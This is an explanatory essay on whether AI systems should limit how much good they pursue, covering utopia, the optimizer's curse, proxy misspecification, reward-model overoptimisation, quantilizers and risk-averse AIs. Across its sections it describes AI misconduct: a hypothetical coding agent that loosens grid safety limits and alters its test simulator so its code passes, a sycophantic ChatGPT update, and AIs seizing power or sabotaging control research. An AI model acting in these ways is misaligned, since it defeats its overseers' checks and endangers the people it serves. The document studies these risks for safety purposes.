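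Traditions may give people a purpose that nobody has to invent. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot couldn't do the remembering for them. Religious people might say the same about prayer and fasting. A few goods would also stay scarce however rich everyone became. Technology can't give everyone higher status than everyone else, so capping material improvement wouldn't forgo any gain in relative status.

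### Whether interest and meaning run out

Some pleasures depend on novelty, and a person who lived for a billion years might run out of it. Bostrom isn't sure whether anyone could exhaust all possible art, but he suggests that people could learn to care about ever finer differences. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns under the same rules. He adds that even if a reader had got all they could from Shakespeare, their 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

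Suppose great art gives someone 10 units of value in the first year and 5% less each year after that, while tea gives 1 unit every year. The total value from the art will never exceed 200 units, however long the person lives.

| Years lived | Value from art | Value from tea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 174 | 40 | 214 |
| 1,400 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

A life 35 times as long is then worth about 7.5 times as much, and nearly all the gain comes from tea. Without renewable pleasures, the extra 1,360 years would add only 26 units. A cap on lifespan therefore forgoes much more value if ordinary pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated.

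Meaning is more difficult, because many people think a meaningful life has to make a difference. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people's lives have meaning partly because they produce something of value, which they couldn't do if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and might have better opportunities to do so than now. In his own theory, meaning comes from having an encompassing purpose beyond ordinary life, which doesn't require producing good results.

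Hammerton thinks this shows that a meaningful life in deep utopia is possible on at least one plausible theory, but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend the theory against its rivals. He also complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh different sources of value against one another. Suppose moving to a deep utopia doubles a person's pleasure from 10 to 20 but halves the meaning in their life from 10 to 5. If the two count equally, the total rises from 20 to 25. If meaning counts three times as much as pleasure, the weighted total falls from 40 to 35. Someone with the second set of weights would have a reason to want a cap, at least for themselves.

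### What might go wrong with the games

Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive as well as Bostrom expects. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands who has talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict from people's genes what they would lift after two years of perfect training, the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If people could also redesign their bodies, athletes would mostly compete over what the rules allow. Religion might have a similar problem if very intelligent people worked out which faith, if any, was true.

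Scott Alexander wishes that Bostrom, who fills part of his book with fables about animals and a space heater, had written a story set in a deep utopia. Alexander isn't sure he could write one himself in which the characters' lives seemed happy and meaningful to a reader today.

His favorite idea, which Bostrom mentions only briefly, is to have zones where utopia doesn't apply. A climber who fell there would really die. It is hard to say whether rescuers should come if the climber begs for help. But such zones weaken one possible argument for a level cap, which is that an AI shouldn't make life so easy that people have nothing left to struggle for. If people who want struggle can live where the AI doesn't help, there is no need to limit what everyone else can have. A stay in such a zone may not feel the same as having no alternative, though, and parents would have to decide whether to raise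 children there.

Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom worries too much about satisfying the values of his own culture. Some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose, and anyone who lived for millions of years would probably change their mind about how much purpose they needed. The review also criticises Bostrom for saying that population growth could eventually make everyone poor again, but not how serious this risk is. A high standard of living for each person might then depend on limiting population.

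### Goods beyond present imagination

The largest gains may come from capacities that people don't yet have. In his 2008 essay on becoming posthuman, Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He discusses the capacities to stay healthy, think and feel. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman, but he leaves aside whether trying would be too risky.

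In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Nick Bostrom imagines a person whose life improves in stages, starting with small changes such as a better memory and more enjoyment of music. At 170, the person plays a new kind of game that is more fun than anything from their first hundred years. Bostrom compares present humans to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. There may be emotions that we can't appreciate because our brains can't produce them.

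Bostrom also offers some evidence that the returns to better capacities don't quickly run out. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with little talent. If improvements are still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be strange if that changed just beyond it. Bostrom admits that gifted people may have developed their talents because they already cared about them more. He also says it is hard to tell whether each further improvement is worth more, less or the same. So his argument counts against a ceiling just above the present human range, but we can't tell from it whether value beyond that range grows linearly or logarithmically.

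People's stated ideals are more modest. In the study by Hornsey and colleagues, the average ideal IQ was about 122, which is higher than roughly 93% of people's but well short of genius. Fewer than one person in ten chose the maximum for happiness. But that maximum was "only happiness, no sadness ever", and someone could reject it without wanting less joy, for example because they would want to feel sad at a friend's funeral.

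In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), one of the reader's possible future selves writes to ask for help in coming into existence. The future self urges people to secure their lives against death, expand their minds and increase their well-being. To suggest what this would be like, the future self asks readers to remember their best moment, then says it was no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun.

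In an essay on the blog Hands and Cities, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks most people's utopias are too small. One of his friends hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith compares such hopes to an example from Bostrom, in which apes wonder whether to become human and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would be right about the bananas but would miss nearly everything that matters.

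Carlsmith treats people's best experiences as proof that life can be at least that good, and thinks it could be much better. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and small changes in its chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels. He says that if he is wrong, it is probably because human values are small, so that people don't or can't care about experiences so much deeper than their own. That would limit how good life could become even if technology had no limits. His argument makes very large gains plausible but gives no estimate of their size.

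Descriptions of utopia rarely appeal to people, which might seem to count against the idea that human lives could become much better. Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports a survey in which several hundred people rated utopias taken from existing books or written by Karnofsky himself. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The most popular was a rich society in which people could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone. A utopia built around government did very badly, although most respondents leaned left.

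Karnofsky attributes the low ratings to the difficulty of describing a utopia. Without conflict, a utopia sounds dull, and a detailed picture of daily life makes it seem that everyone must live the same way. Anything very different from the present also feels alien. A description of the modern world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though their lives were probably much worse than ours. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people would dislike living in a utopia, but they suggest that nobody should impose a single design on everyone.

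New capacities could also make life worse in ways nobody can imagine. Bostrom says some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. His imaginary letter-writer warns that pursuing utopia may bring out the worst in people, and advises them to "go easy" on engineering paradise until they are wise enough to do it well. The change could be as gradual as a baby growing into an adult. People could follow that advice under a rate cap or a step cap, but a permanent level cap would stop them partway, at a point chosen by people who had never experienced anything better.

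## How often pursuing more good backfires

Human lives may be able to become enormously better, but an AI that pushed hard for this could still leave people worse off than a less ambitious one would. It can't observe goodness directly, so it has to rely on estimates or on a *proxy* (a measurable stand-in, such as a patient's satisfaction rating), and both can be wrong.

A plan can do less good than the AI predicted and still be much better than nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an AI's performance detrimental only if people would have done better without the AI. Because even a robot that knocks over a vase meets that description, they also measure how bad a failure is. Their scale runs from how well off people would have been without the AI down to how well off they would be in a world unrelated to human preferences, where they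 have lost everything past efforts had gained them.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are right on average. An option can come top because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, and usually both are partly true. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets nothing. (Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the paper's other figures, but disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.)

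Suppose the health ministry's AI compares 100 plans whose true values differ. The true values have a variance of 1 around an average of 0, and so do the errors in the estimates. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and the highest of 100 is typically about 2.51 standard deviations above the average:

estimated value of the winner = 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.5

true value of the winner = 3.5 / 2 ≈ 1.8

The true value is half the estimate because only half the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between plans. The ministry still does better than if it had picked a plan at random, which would have given it 0 on average. The best-looking of 10,000 plans has an estimated value of 5.4 and a true value of 2.7. A cap that stopped the AI after ten plans would reduce the true value to 1.1, so the optimizer's curse alone is no reason for a cap.

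The curse can do harm when the ministry compares the winner with an option whose value it already knows. Suppose all 100 ambitious plans have a 10% risk of failure, and the AI's estimates of that risk are typically off by 2 percentage points. The safest-looking plan will appear to have about a 5% risk. The ministry will think this plan is worth 45,000 life-years and choose it over the modest plan, which is sure to gain 10,000, even though the ambitious plan is really worth −10,000.

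The remedy is to correct the estimates. In the example with varying true values, the ministry should halve every estimate. If some estimates are less reliable than others, it should shrink those more, which can change the ranking. With the same spread of true values, a familiar plan with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, while a novel plan with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75. This favours tested plans without forbidding novel ones. But the ministry has to know roughly how large its errors are, and their size is hardest to judge for plans unlike anything people have tried.

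### When the target leaves something out

More optimisation can lower true value if the AI's target omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers tell the AI to increase only revenue and engagement.

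True value is the sum of the four scores. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can total at most 100. The table shows what happens if revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
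| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI helps, because the site has plenty of diversity and little revenue. After the halfway point, it reduces the goods omitted from the proxy by more than it increases the others. The proxy score rises the whole time, so a designer who watched only that score would never notice that the AI had begun to do more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an AI will eventually make people worse off, whatever method it uses, if several conditions hold:

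- It pursues a fixed target that leaves out at least one thing people value.
- The things people value compete for limited resources.
- Pushing any of them far enough leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable.
- Something the target omits can fall low enough to do serious damage.
- The AI never stops optimising.

These conditions are plausible for a website dividing a fixed amount of attention, but less so when an AI creates new resources. If the AI finds a cheaper way to make a vaccine, the ministry has more money for everything else, and people may gain for a long time before the omission hurts them.

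Listing everything people value doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though the AI cares about all the same attributes as people do. In a simple example, the state that scores highest on the proxy is the one people like least. Under weak optimisation the AI might end up in almost any state, but under strong optimisation it almost certainly ends up in the worst one. The paper shows that such proxies can exist, but not that developers are likely to choose one.

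Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two solutions. One is to make the AI keep everything the proxy omits at its present level, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. With this restriction, the AI can forgo a lot of good. In the website example it would allow no improvement, because all the users' attention is already in use.

The other method is for people to keep revising the target so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The second condition amounts to a rate cap. By combining the two methods, people can eventually reach the best possible state, so in theory the cap only delays them. In practice, they would have to recognise what matters most at each stage. If an AI might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch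 it off at once.

### When a few errors are enormous

Even if the target omits nothing, a few very large errors can make strong optimisation useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat an action's score as its true value plus an error. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

Some errors are *light-tailed*, meaning extreme ones are vanishingly rare, as extreme heights are among people. If the tails are light enough and the errors are unrelated to true value, choosing actions with ever higher scores leads to ever higher true value, as long as true value has no upper limit. *Heavy-tailed* errors are more like wealth, where a few people have thousands of times as much as the rest. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value, nearly all the highest scores result from large errors, and an action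 chosen for its high score is no better on average than one picked without looking at the scores.

The table covers the ministry's plans again and adds a case in which one estimate in 1,000 is too high by an amount so large and variable that it far exceeds any real difference between plans.

| Plans compared | True value of the winner, ordinary errors | True value of the winner, with rare huge errors |
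|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With the rare errors, the ministry gets the best result by comparing about 150 plans. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly choose one with a huge error. That isn't a catastrophe, because such a plan is only average. It would be harmful if whatever raised its score also hurt people. Kwa and colleagues think errors and true value are probably related in practice, so the two results may not apply exactly.

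They also tested two reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and ambiguous in one, and even a deliberate search for text with unusually high scores found only small gains. But heavy tails are common outside the laboratory. An AI that tried to count future generations would be especially exposed to them, because a small mistake about the chance of settling other galaxies could add trillions of lives to a plan's score.

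### How much an AI would need to know

A more capable AI can do more damage when it pursues the wrong target. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) point out that a robot acting at random would probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. Together, these changes leave the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

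They calculate a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a target must contain to be safe. It is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the AI needs in case its first choices prove impossible.

Suppose the AI needs a billion alternatives. If an arbitrary goal would achieve 1% of the possible value and safety requires 50%, the formula gives about 2.3 bits for each alternative, or about 290 megabytes in total, which developers could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying even one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and nobody could supply a billion times that.

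The larger figure is based on the assumption that the AI can't use what it learns about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, to judge the others. That seems too pessimistic. For example, an AI that knows people hate blackouts in hospitals can guess how they feel about blackouts in schools.

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". If the AI knows anything at all about people's preferences, and some of its default policies are better than others, there is a proxy and a limit on optimisation that together do better than having no AI. This is a mathematical argument for some kind of cap, but the proof doesn't show where to set the limit or whether the gain would be worth having.

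### What happens in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton looked for the point where optimisation starts to do harm. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure true quality exactly, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then either trained a language model to score highly on a proxy, or had it write *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest. As they optimised harder, the proxy's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell.

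Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the ones it gave at the start. The curves that fitted the gold scores were

best of *n* answers: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

training by reinforcement: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α reflects how much optimisation helps at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. Choosing the best of *n* answers moves the KL divergence to ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 to illustrate the shape.

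| Answers compared | Gain in true quality | Share of the highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 1 million | 1.02 | 81% |
| 200 billion | 0 | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so someone who stops at 100 answers instead of 1,400 loses only 6% of the possible gain. In this formula, stopping too early loses at most 1.25, but the loss from going on too long has no limit. That is a good reason to stop on the early side when nobody knows where the peak is.

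Newer models often show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to write stories, with other Qwen3 models as judges. A larger model trained on readers' votes stood in for true quality. In one run, the writing model's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the main training period. The ratings work like chess ratings, so on the usual scale the final version would win about 15% of contests against its earlier best.

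Some runs declined less. Across eight matched comparisons, writers lost an average of 130 points from their peak when the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, and 60 when it gave only the verdict.

The peak was also hard to predict. With reasoning judges of the same size, the largest writer peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well they trained a writer. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size but produced the worse writer in seven of the eight comparisons. One judge trained better writers when its accuracy was 79.2% than later, when it had reached 82.3%.

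The stand-in for true quality had its own weaknesses. In one highly rated set of stories, 94% began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of judge, it picked the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a difference. The experiment therefore shows how easily two measures of quality can diverge, but not exactly when human readers would have stopped enjoying the stories.

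Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tried to work out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made between answers, *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow, σ is how much the answers vary in quality and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a typical question. Developers should therefore let *K* grow roughly in line with the logarithm of *pM*. Beyond that, more optimisation can't help and may do harm.

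With 300,000 comparisons, the limit on *K* is about 8.7 if *p* is 1% and 11 if *p* is 10%. For someone choosing the best of *n* answers, these limits correspond to an *n* of about 16,000 and about 160,000. Since nobody knows *p* precisely, the formula gives only a rough idea of when to stop.

Aouad and colleagues confirmed that the height of the peak grows with the square root of ln *M*, as the theory predicts, so feedback has steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. But the researchers found each peak by checking the gold scores, which developers don't have when trying to please real people.

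*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human judgements also slows the decline, although each round helps less than the one before. Together, these experiments show that an AI optimising a learned score overshoots often enough that developers should expect it and look for it, but they don't show how often an AI that runs hospitals would overshoot.

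### The flattering chatbot

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people. The model praised bad ideas and sometimes encouraged users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but not whether the answer was good for them. As with the recommendation website, improving the AI on what the developers measured made it worse in a way they didn't measure.

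OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. A few expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Stopping training as soon as users' approval began to fall would not have helped, because their approval hadn't fallen. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on users' immediate reactions.

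### Ceilings and machines that settle for enough

Developers could apply a level cap to the proxy, so that the AI stops at a set score. On the recommendation website, a cap of 10 would achieve the highest possible true value, a cap of 6 about 70% of the possible gain, and a cap of 14 no gain. If the cap is permanent, people also forgo whatever the AI could have done later with a better target.

A ceiling on the score doesn't control how the AI reaches it. In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficing machine may have no reason not to build a maximizer. Suppose the ministry tells its AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of raising healthy life expectancy to 80. The AI might build a second AI that pursues life expectancy without limit. This plan would be very likely to reach 80, so it meets the requirement, and the first AI has no reason to prefer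 a gentler one. A machine that settles for enough therefore also needs limits on its methods.

Early stopping stops the AI after a set amount of optimisation, whatever its score. This sacrifices little if developers stop near the peak in quality, but a fixed stopping time would have suited some of the story writers much better than others. Developers can instead stop when an independent measure of quality starts to fall. That works only if the measure doesn't miss the same problems as the proxy, and if the AI hasn't already made an irreversible mistake.

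Another version limits how far the AI's behaviour may move from its starting point, usually by penalising KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues found that this limit can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. The AI can then get an extremely high average score while hardly changing its average behaviour, by acting normally almost all the time and very occasionally doing something that is mistakenly given an enormous score. To prevent this, developers have to limit how much more likely any single action can become.

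### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, have such a limit. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as plans that human officials might propose. It ranks them by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level, even if the AI's estimates are completely wrong. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level.

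The table applies this to the ministry's plans, with ordinary errors in the estimates. The last two columns show the gain minus the worst expected harm.

| Top fraction *q* | Expected gain | Maximum multiple of ordinary harm | Worst-case net gain if ordinary harm is 0.001 | Worst-case net gain if ordinary harm is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 100 | 1.78 | 0.88 |
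| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | −7.6 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% doubles the gain but multiplies the possible harm by 100. The best fraction therefore depends on how dangerous ordinary plans are. If ordinary plans are very safe, the ministry can be fairly selective.

However, a quantilizer rarely does anything ordinary people wouldn't. If only one official in a billion would think of a particular cure, an AI with a *q* of 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing it. This limit would sacrifice many of the benefits people want from a very capable AI.

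A quantilizer's safety also depends on the actions it starts from. If officials' plans have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, a *q* of 1% could raise the chance to one in 100. The guarantee weakens further when harm results from a combination of choices. Over five linked choices, each from the top 1%, a harmful combination could become ten billion (100⁵) times as likely. The ministry can avoid this compounding by having the AI choose whole plans instead of separate steps.

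Heavy-tailed errors can still eliminate the gain. If one estimate in 1,000 is far too high, choosing from the top 1% gives a gain of about 1.7. Choosing from the top 0.1% gives a gain of about zero, because nearly everything in that group is a mistake. The limit on harm holds in both cases.

### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes limiting how much risk an AI is willing to take rather than how much good it does. The AI would value extra resources less and less as it acquired more, so it would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. An AI that had secretly developed the wrong goals would then prefer a reliable wage to a risky attempt to seize power.

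In their main example, the AI's utility from wealth *w* in dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

which can never exceed 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it practically everything, and a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. It will cooperate for about $394, or some 10 cents a day. If its aversion to risk is 10,000 times weaker, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable AIs. At the same odds, an AI that didn't mind risk at all would want about 98% of the universe.

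This approach may sacrifice very little good, because the AI would be cautious about its own pay but not about the ministry's life-years. Hedge funds design traders' bonuses so that people who are careful with their own money still take sensible risks with the fund's, and the ministry could pay its AI in a similar way. The AI could then still recommend the ambitious plan at a 5% risk of failure.

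An AI whose only goal is human welfare could become risk-averse about welfare itself. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because following it would add a tiny risk of a hellish future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Paying the AI would help somewhat, since it could use the money to soften a catastrophe, but Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. A beneficent AI would also have to respect rules and instructions.

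The deal also fails if an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, so it can't restrain one that is nearly sure to succeed. In a discussion published by Forethought, one reader worried that less powerful AIs would no longer make failed attempts that might warn people of the danger. The reply was that people could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals, which would give the same warning without the damage.

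Nobody can safely test whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to much larger ones. Forethought reports that it did, substantially but imperfectly, even at astronomical stakes. In the forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's authors was still unsure whether the method would work reliably on superintelligent AIs.

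Even if the training works perfectly, it does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. An AI rewarded for raising patients' satisfaction ratings may still flatter them instead of treating them, because flattery is a safe way to earn the reward.

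## Limits AI developers have placed on doing good

Developers already limit the good their AIs try to do. OpenAI wants its models to wait until someone asks, Microsoft wants to restrict very capable systems to particular fields, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. All three companies want people's lives to keep improving, and none of these limits caps how good those lives can become. They restrict only who decides on an improvement, how an AI may pursue it, or how soon it comes.

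### OpenAI's mandate cap

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Its March 2026 explanation describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products with them, and from users. If instructions conflict, the higher authority's instructions take priority. The company's goal of benefiting humanity is not one of those instructions, though it helps in interpreting ambiguous rules.

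OpenAI's two connected reasons are that it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom and that it doesn't want to judge what is moral. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would break the rules by telling the user to justify the business ethically first. Anyone who wants AI to save as many lives as possible will find this hard to accept. But a model that lectured tobacco sellers would be applying its developer's views to a legal trade, and another developer might disapprove of alcohol or meat.

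OpenAI doesn't think more intelligent models will make such rules unnecessary. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it can't settle which values should take priority. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the models would decide what that meant, and the public would have no detailed rules to debate.

The Model Spec caps models' mandate to do good, with a few exceptions. Forethought's essay on AI as a good citizen quotes a passage of the Model Spec that instructs models to try to prevent imminent harm, though the examples mostly concern danger to the user. Models should also assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users weakly prefer that humanity flourish. That assumption can never override an instruction, and models may not take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

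OpenAI also sets a mild step cap for models that carry out tasks on their own. It tells them to keep irreversible actions to a minimum, prefer reversible methods, avoid unpleasant surprises and do nothing out of proportion to the task. If the health ministry asked such a model to clean up its patient database, the model should archive duplicate records instead of deleting them. But models have to balance these rules against finishing the job quickly and well, so the cap is not absolute.

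Both caps are easier to change than a law or a treaty. OpenAI revises the Model Spec in response to public criticism, and the document usually describes behaviour the company expects its models to achieve within about three months. OpenAI also admits that its current models don't fully match the document, so the written cap is only a rough guide to how much unrequested help people get.

### The case for a good citizen

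In the Forethought essay, also from March 2026, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that AI should sometimes do good that nobody asked for. They start with people who do this. A lorry driver stops to help at a car crash, even though the delivery will be late. A delivery driver notices that an elderly resident hasn't collected their post for days and knocks on the door. An employee of a social media company tells its leaders about bullying on the platform, although reporting it isn't part of the job.

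MacAskill and Davidson's examples from professional work are closer to what AI might do. A city planner designing a housing development could warn about flooding and suggest better drainage. A financial adviser could mention that a client can leave money to charity and explain the tax consequences. They think the combined benefits could be enormous once AIs run research organisations and advise governments.

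OpenAI's rule prevents little good when the user already wants to help the people affected. A health ministry would want to hear about bad wells, so an AI serving the ministry's interests would mention them anyway. But suppose a mining company asks for a quarry plan, and the AI notices that pumping will dry up a neighbouring village's wells in ten years. The plan is legal and the danger isn't imminent. Under OpenAI's rules, the AI might mention the wells because the company could face a lawsuit, whereas MacAskill and Davidson would want it to mention them for the villagers' sake.

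Suppose an AI works on a million plans like this every year, and one in 1,000 contains a serious danger to outsiders that would be easy to remove. If the AI points out all of these dangers and its users act on half, they remove 500. If it also raises a false alarm about 1% of the other plans, users will read about 10,000 needless warnings. At a minute each, that is 20 minutes of reading for every danger removed, which seems well worth it, provided users don't get so tired of false alarms that they ignore the real ones.

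MacAskill and Davidson consider two main objections. The first is that AI companies could use these drives to impose their own values, or even to turn public opinion against regulation. They answer that the drives should be uncontroversial and that companies should publish them. An AI shouldn't look for chances to expand or restrict access to abortion, for example, because many people would regard either as harmful. One way to decide what is uncontroversial is to ask what users in general would want AIs to do, including when other people are using them.

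A commenter, Tony Senanayake, objected that majorities can overlook minorities, and suggested that elected governments should help to draw the line. Asking users would also leave out people who don't use the AI, who may include the villagers. These are good reasons for an AI to be careful about what it does without being asked, but they are weaker reasons against only speaking up. The mining company can ignore a warning about wells, unlike Shiffrin's islanders, who had no chance to decline the gold that fell on them.

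### Reducing the risk of power-seeking

The second objection is that an AI that cares about human flourishing might seize power to bring about that flourishing, or a distorted version of it. MacAskill and Davidson suggest five ways to reduce this risk.

| Safeguard | Why it might help | Benefit it may sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Train virtues, rules and simple habits instead of goals | An AI that isn't pursuing an outcome has less reason to seek power | The AI may do less good in situations nobody foresaw |
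| Make the drives depend on context | Copies of the AI doing different jobs have different drives, so they are less likely to conspire | The right drive may not switch on in an unfamiliar situation |
| Give the drives low priority | Honesty, obedience to the law and human control come first | They name none |
| Train the drives less on long tasks | The drives are less likely to be what leads an AI to seize power | The drives do less good |
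| Put the drives in written instructions, not in training | The AI acts on them only because it follows instructions, and people can read them | The AI may apply them less skilfully |

They therefore acknowledge that four of the five limits may prevent some good. The third must do so too, because the AI gives up low-priority help whenever it conflicts with something more important. If the mining company had told the AI to discuss only the quarry's layout, the AI would probably have had to keep quiet about the wells.

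The first safeguard is also incomplete, according to a footnote in the essay. A habit of mentioning easy ways to improve society relies on some idea of a better society, and training might accidentally turn that idea into a goal. To recover some of the lost benefit, MacAskill and Davidson propose that people and separate AI systems work out which habits do the most good, then train those habits into the AIs that the public uses. The developers could repeat this as the world changed. Those AIs would then never have to calculate what is best for humanity.

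Another commenter, Jobst Heitzig, has tried something like the fifth safeguard. He gave a bot written instructions to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximise it. He reports that the bot often forgets this limit and tells people it is trying to maximise empowerment. This is one person's experience with one bot, and it concerns what the bot says more than what it does. Still, it suggests that developers should test whether an AI respects a written limit before relying on it.

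Giving an AI a drive to do good unasked also makes its bad behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a company catches its AI sabotaging research on how to control AI. If the AI had no drive to help society, the sabotage would be strong evidence that it was dangerous. If it had one, it might have believed that the research would let somebody build an AI with secret loyalties. MacAskill and Davidson call this ambiguity a real drawback. They would reduce it by ranking bans on sabotage and deception above any wish to help. Sabotage would then still show that the training had gone wrong, though not necessarily that the AI wanted power.

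### Separate systems, or good citizens later

MacAskill and Davidson also suggest that a company could build two kinds of AI. The AIs it uses internally to develop and test new models are the most dangerous if they have the wrong aims, because they could sabotage the next generation, so these would simply follow instructions. AIs for the public would have the prosocial drives. MacAskill and Davidson think these public AIs could provide most of the benefits, such as helping to prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

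A company's leaders might use an obedient internal AI to seize power. The essay suggests logging and monitoring how the company uses its AI, and perhaps adding some prosocial drives through written instructions.

If building two kinds of AI is impractical, a company could start with AIs that refuse harmful requests but otherwise do only what people ask, and add prosocial drives once it knows how to do so safely. This temporary mandate cap would forgo little good if the most dangerous period is short and comes before AI is in wide use. It would forgo much more if AI transforms the economy for many years before that period, because businesses and governments would have relied on AIs without prosocial drives throughout.

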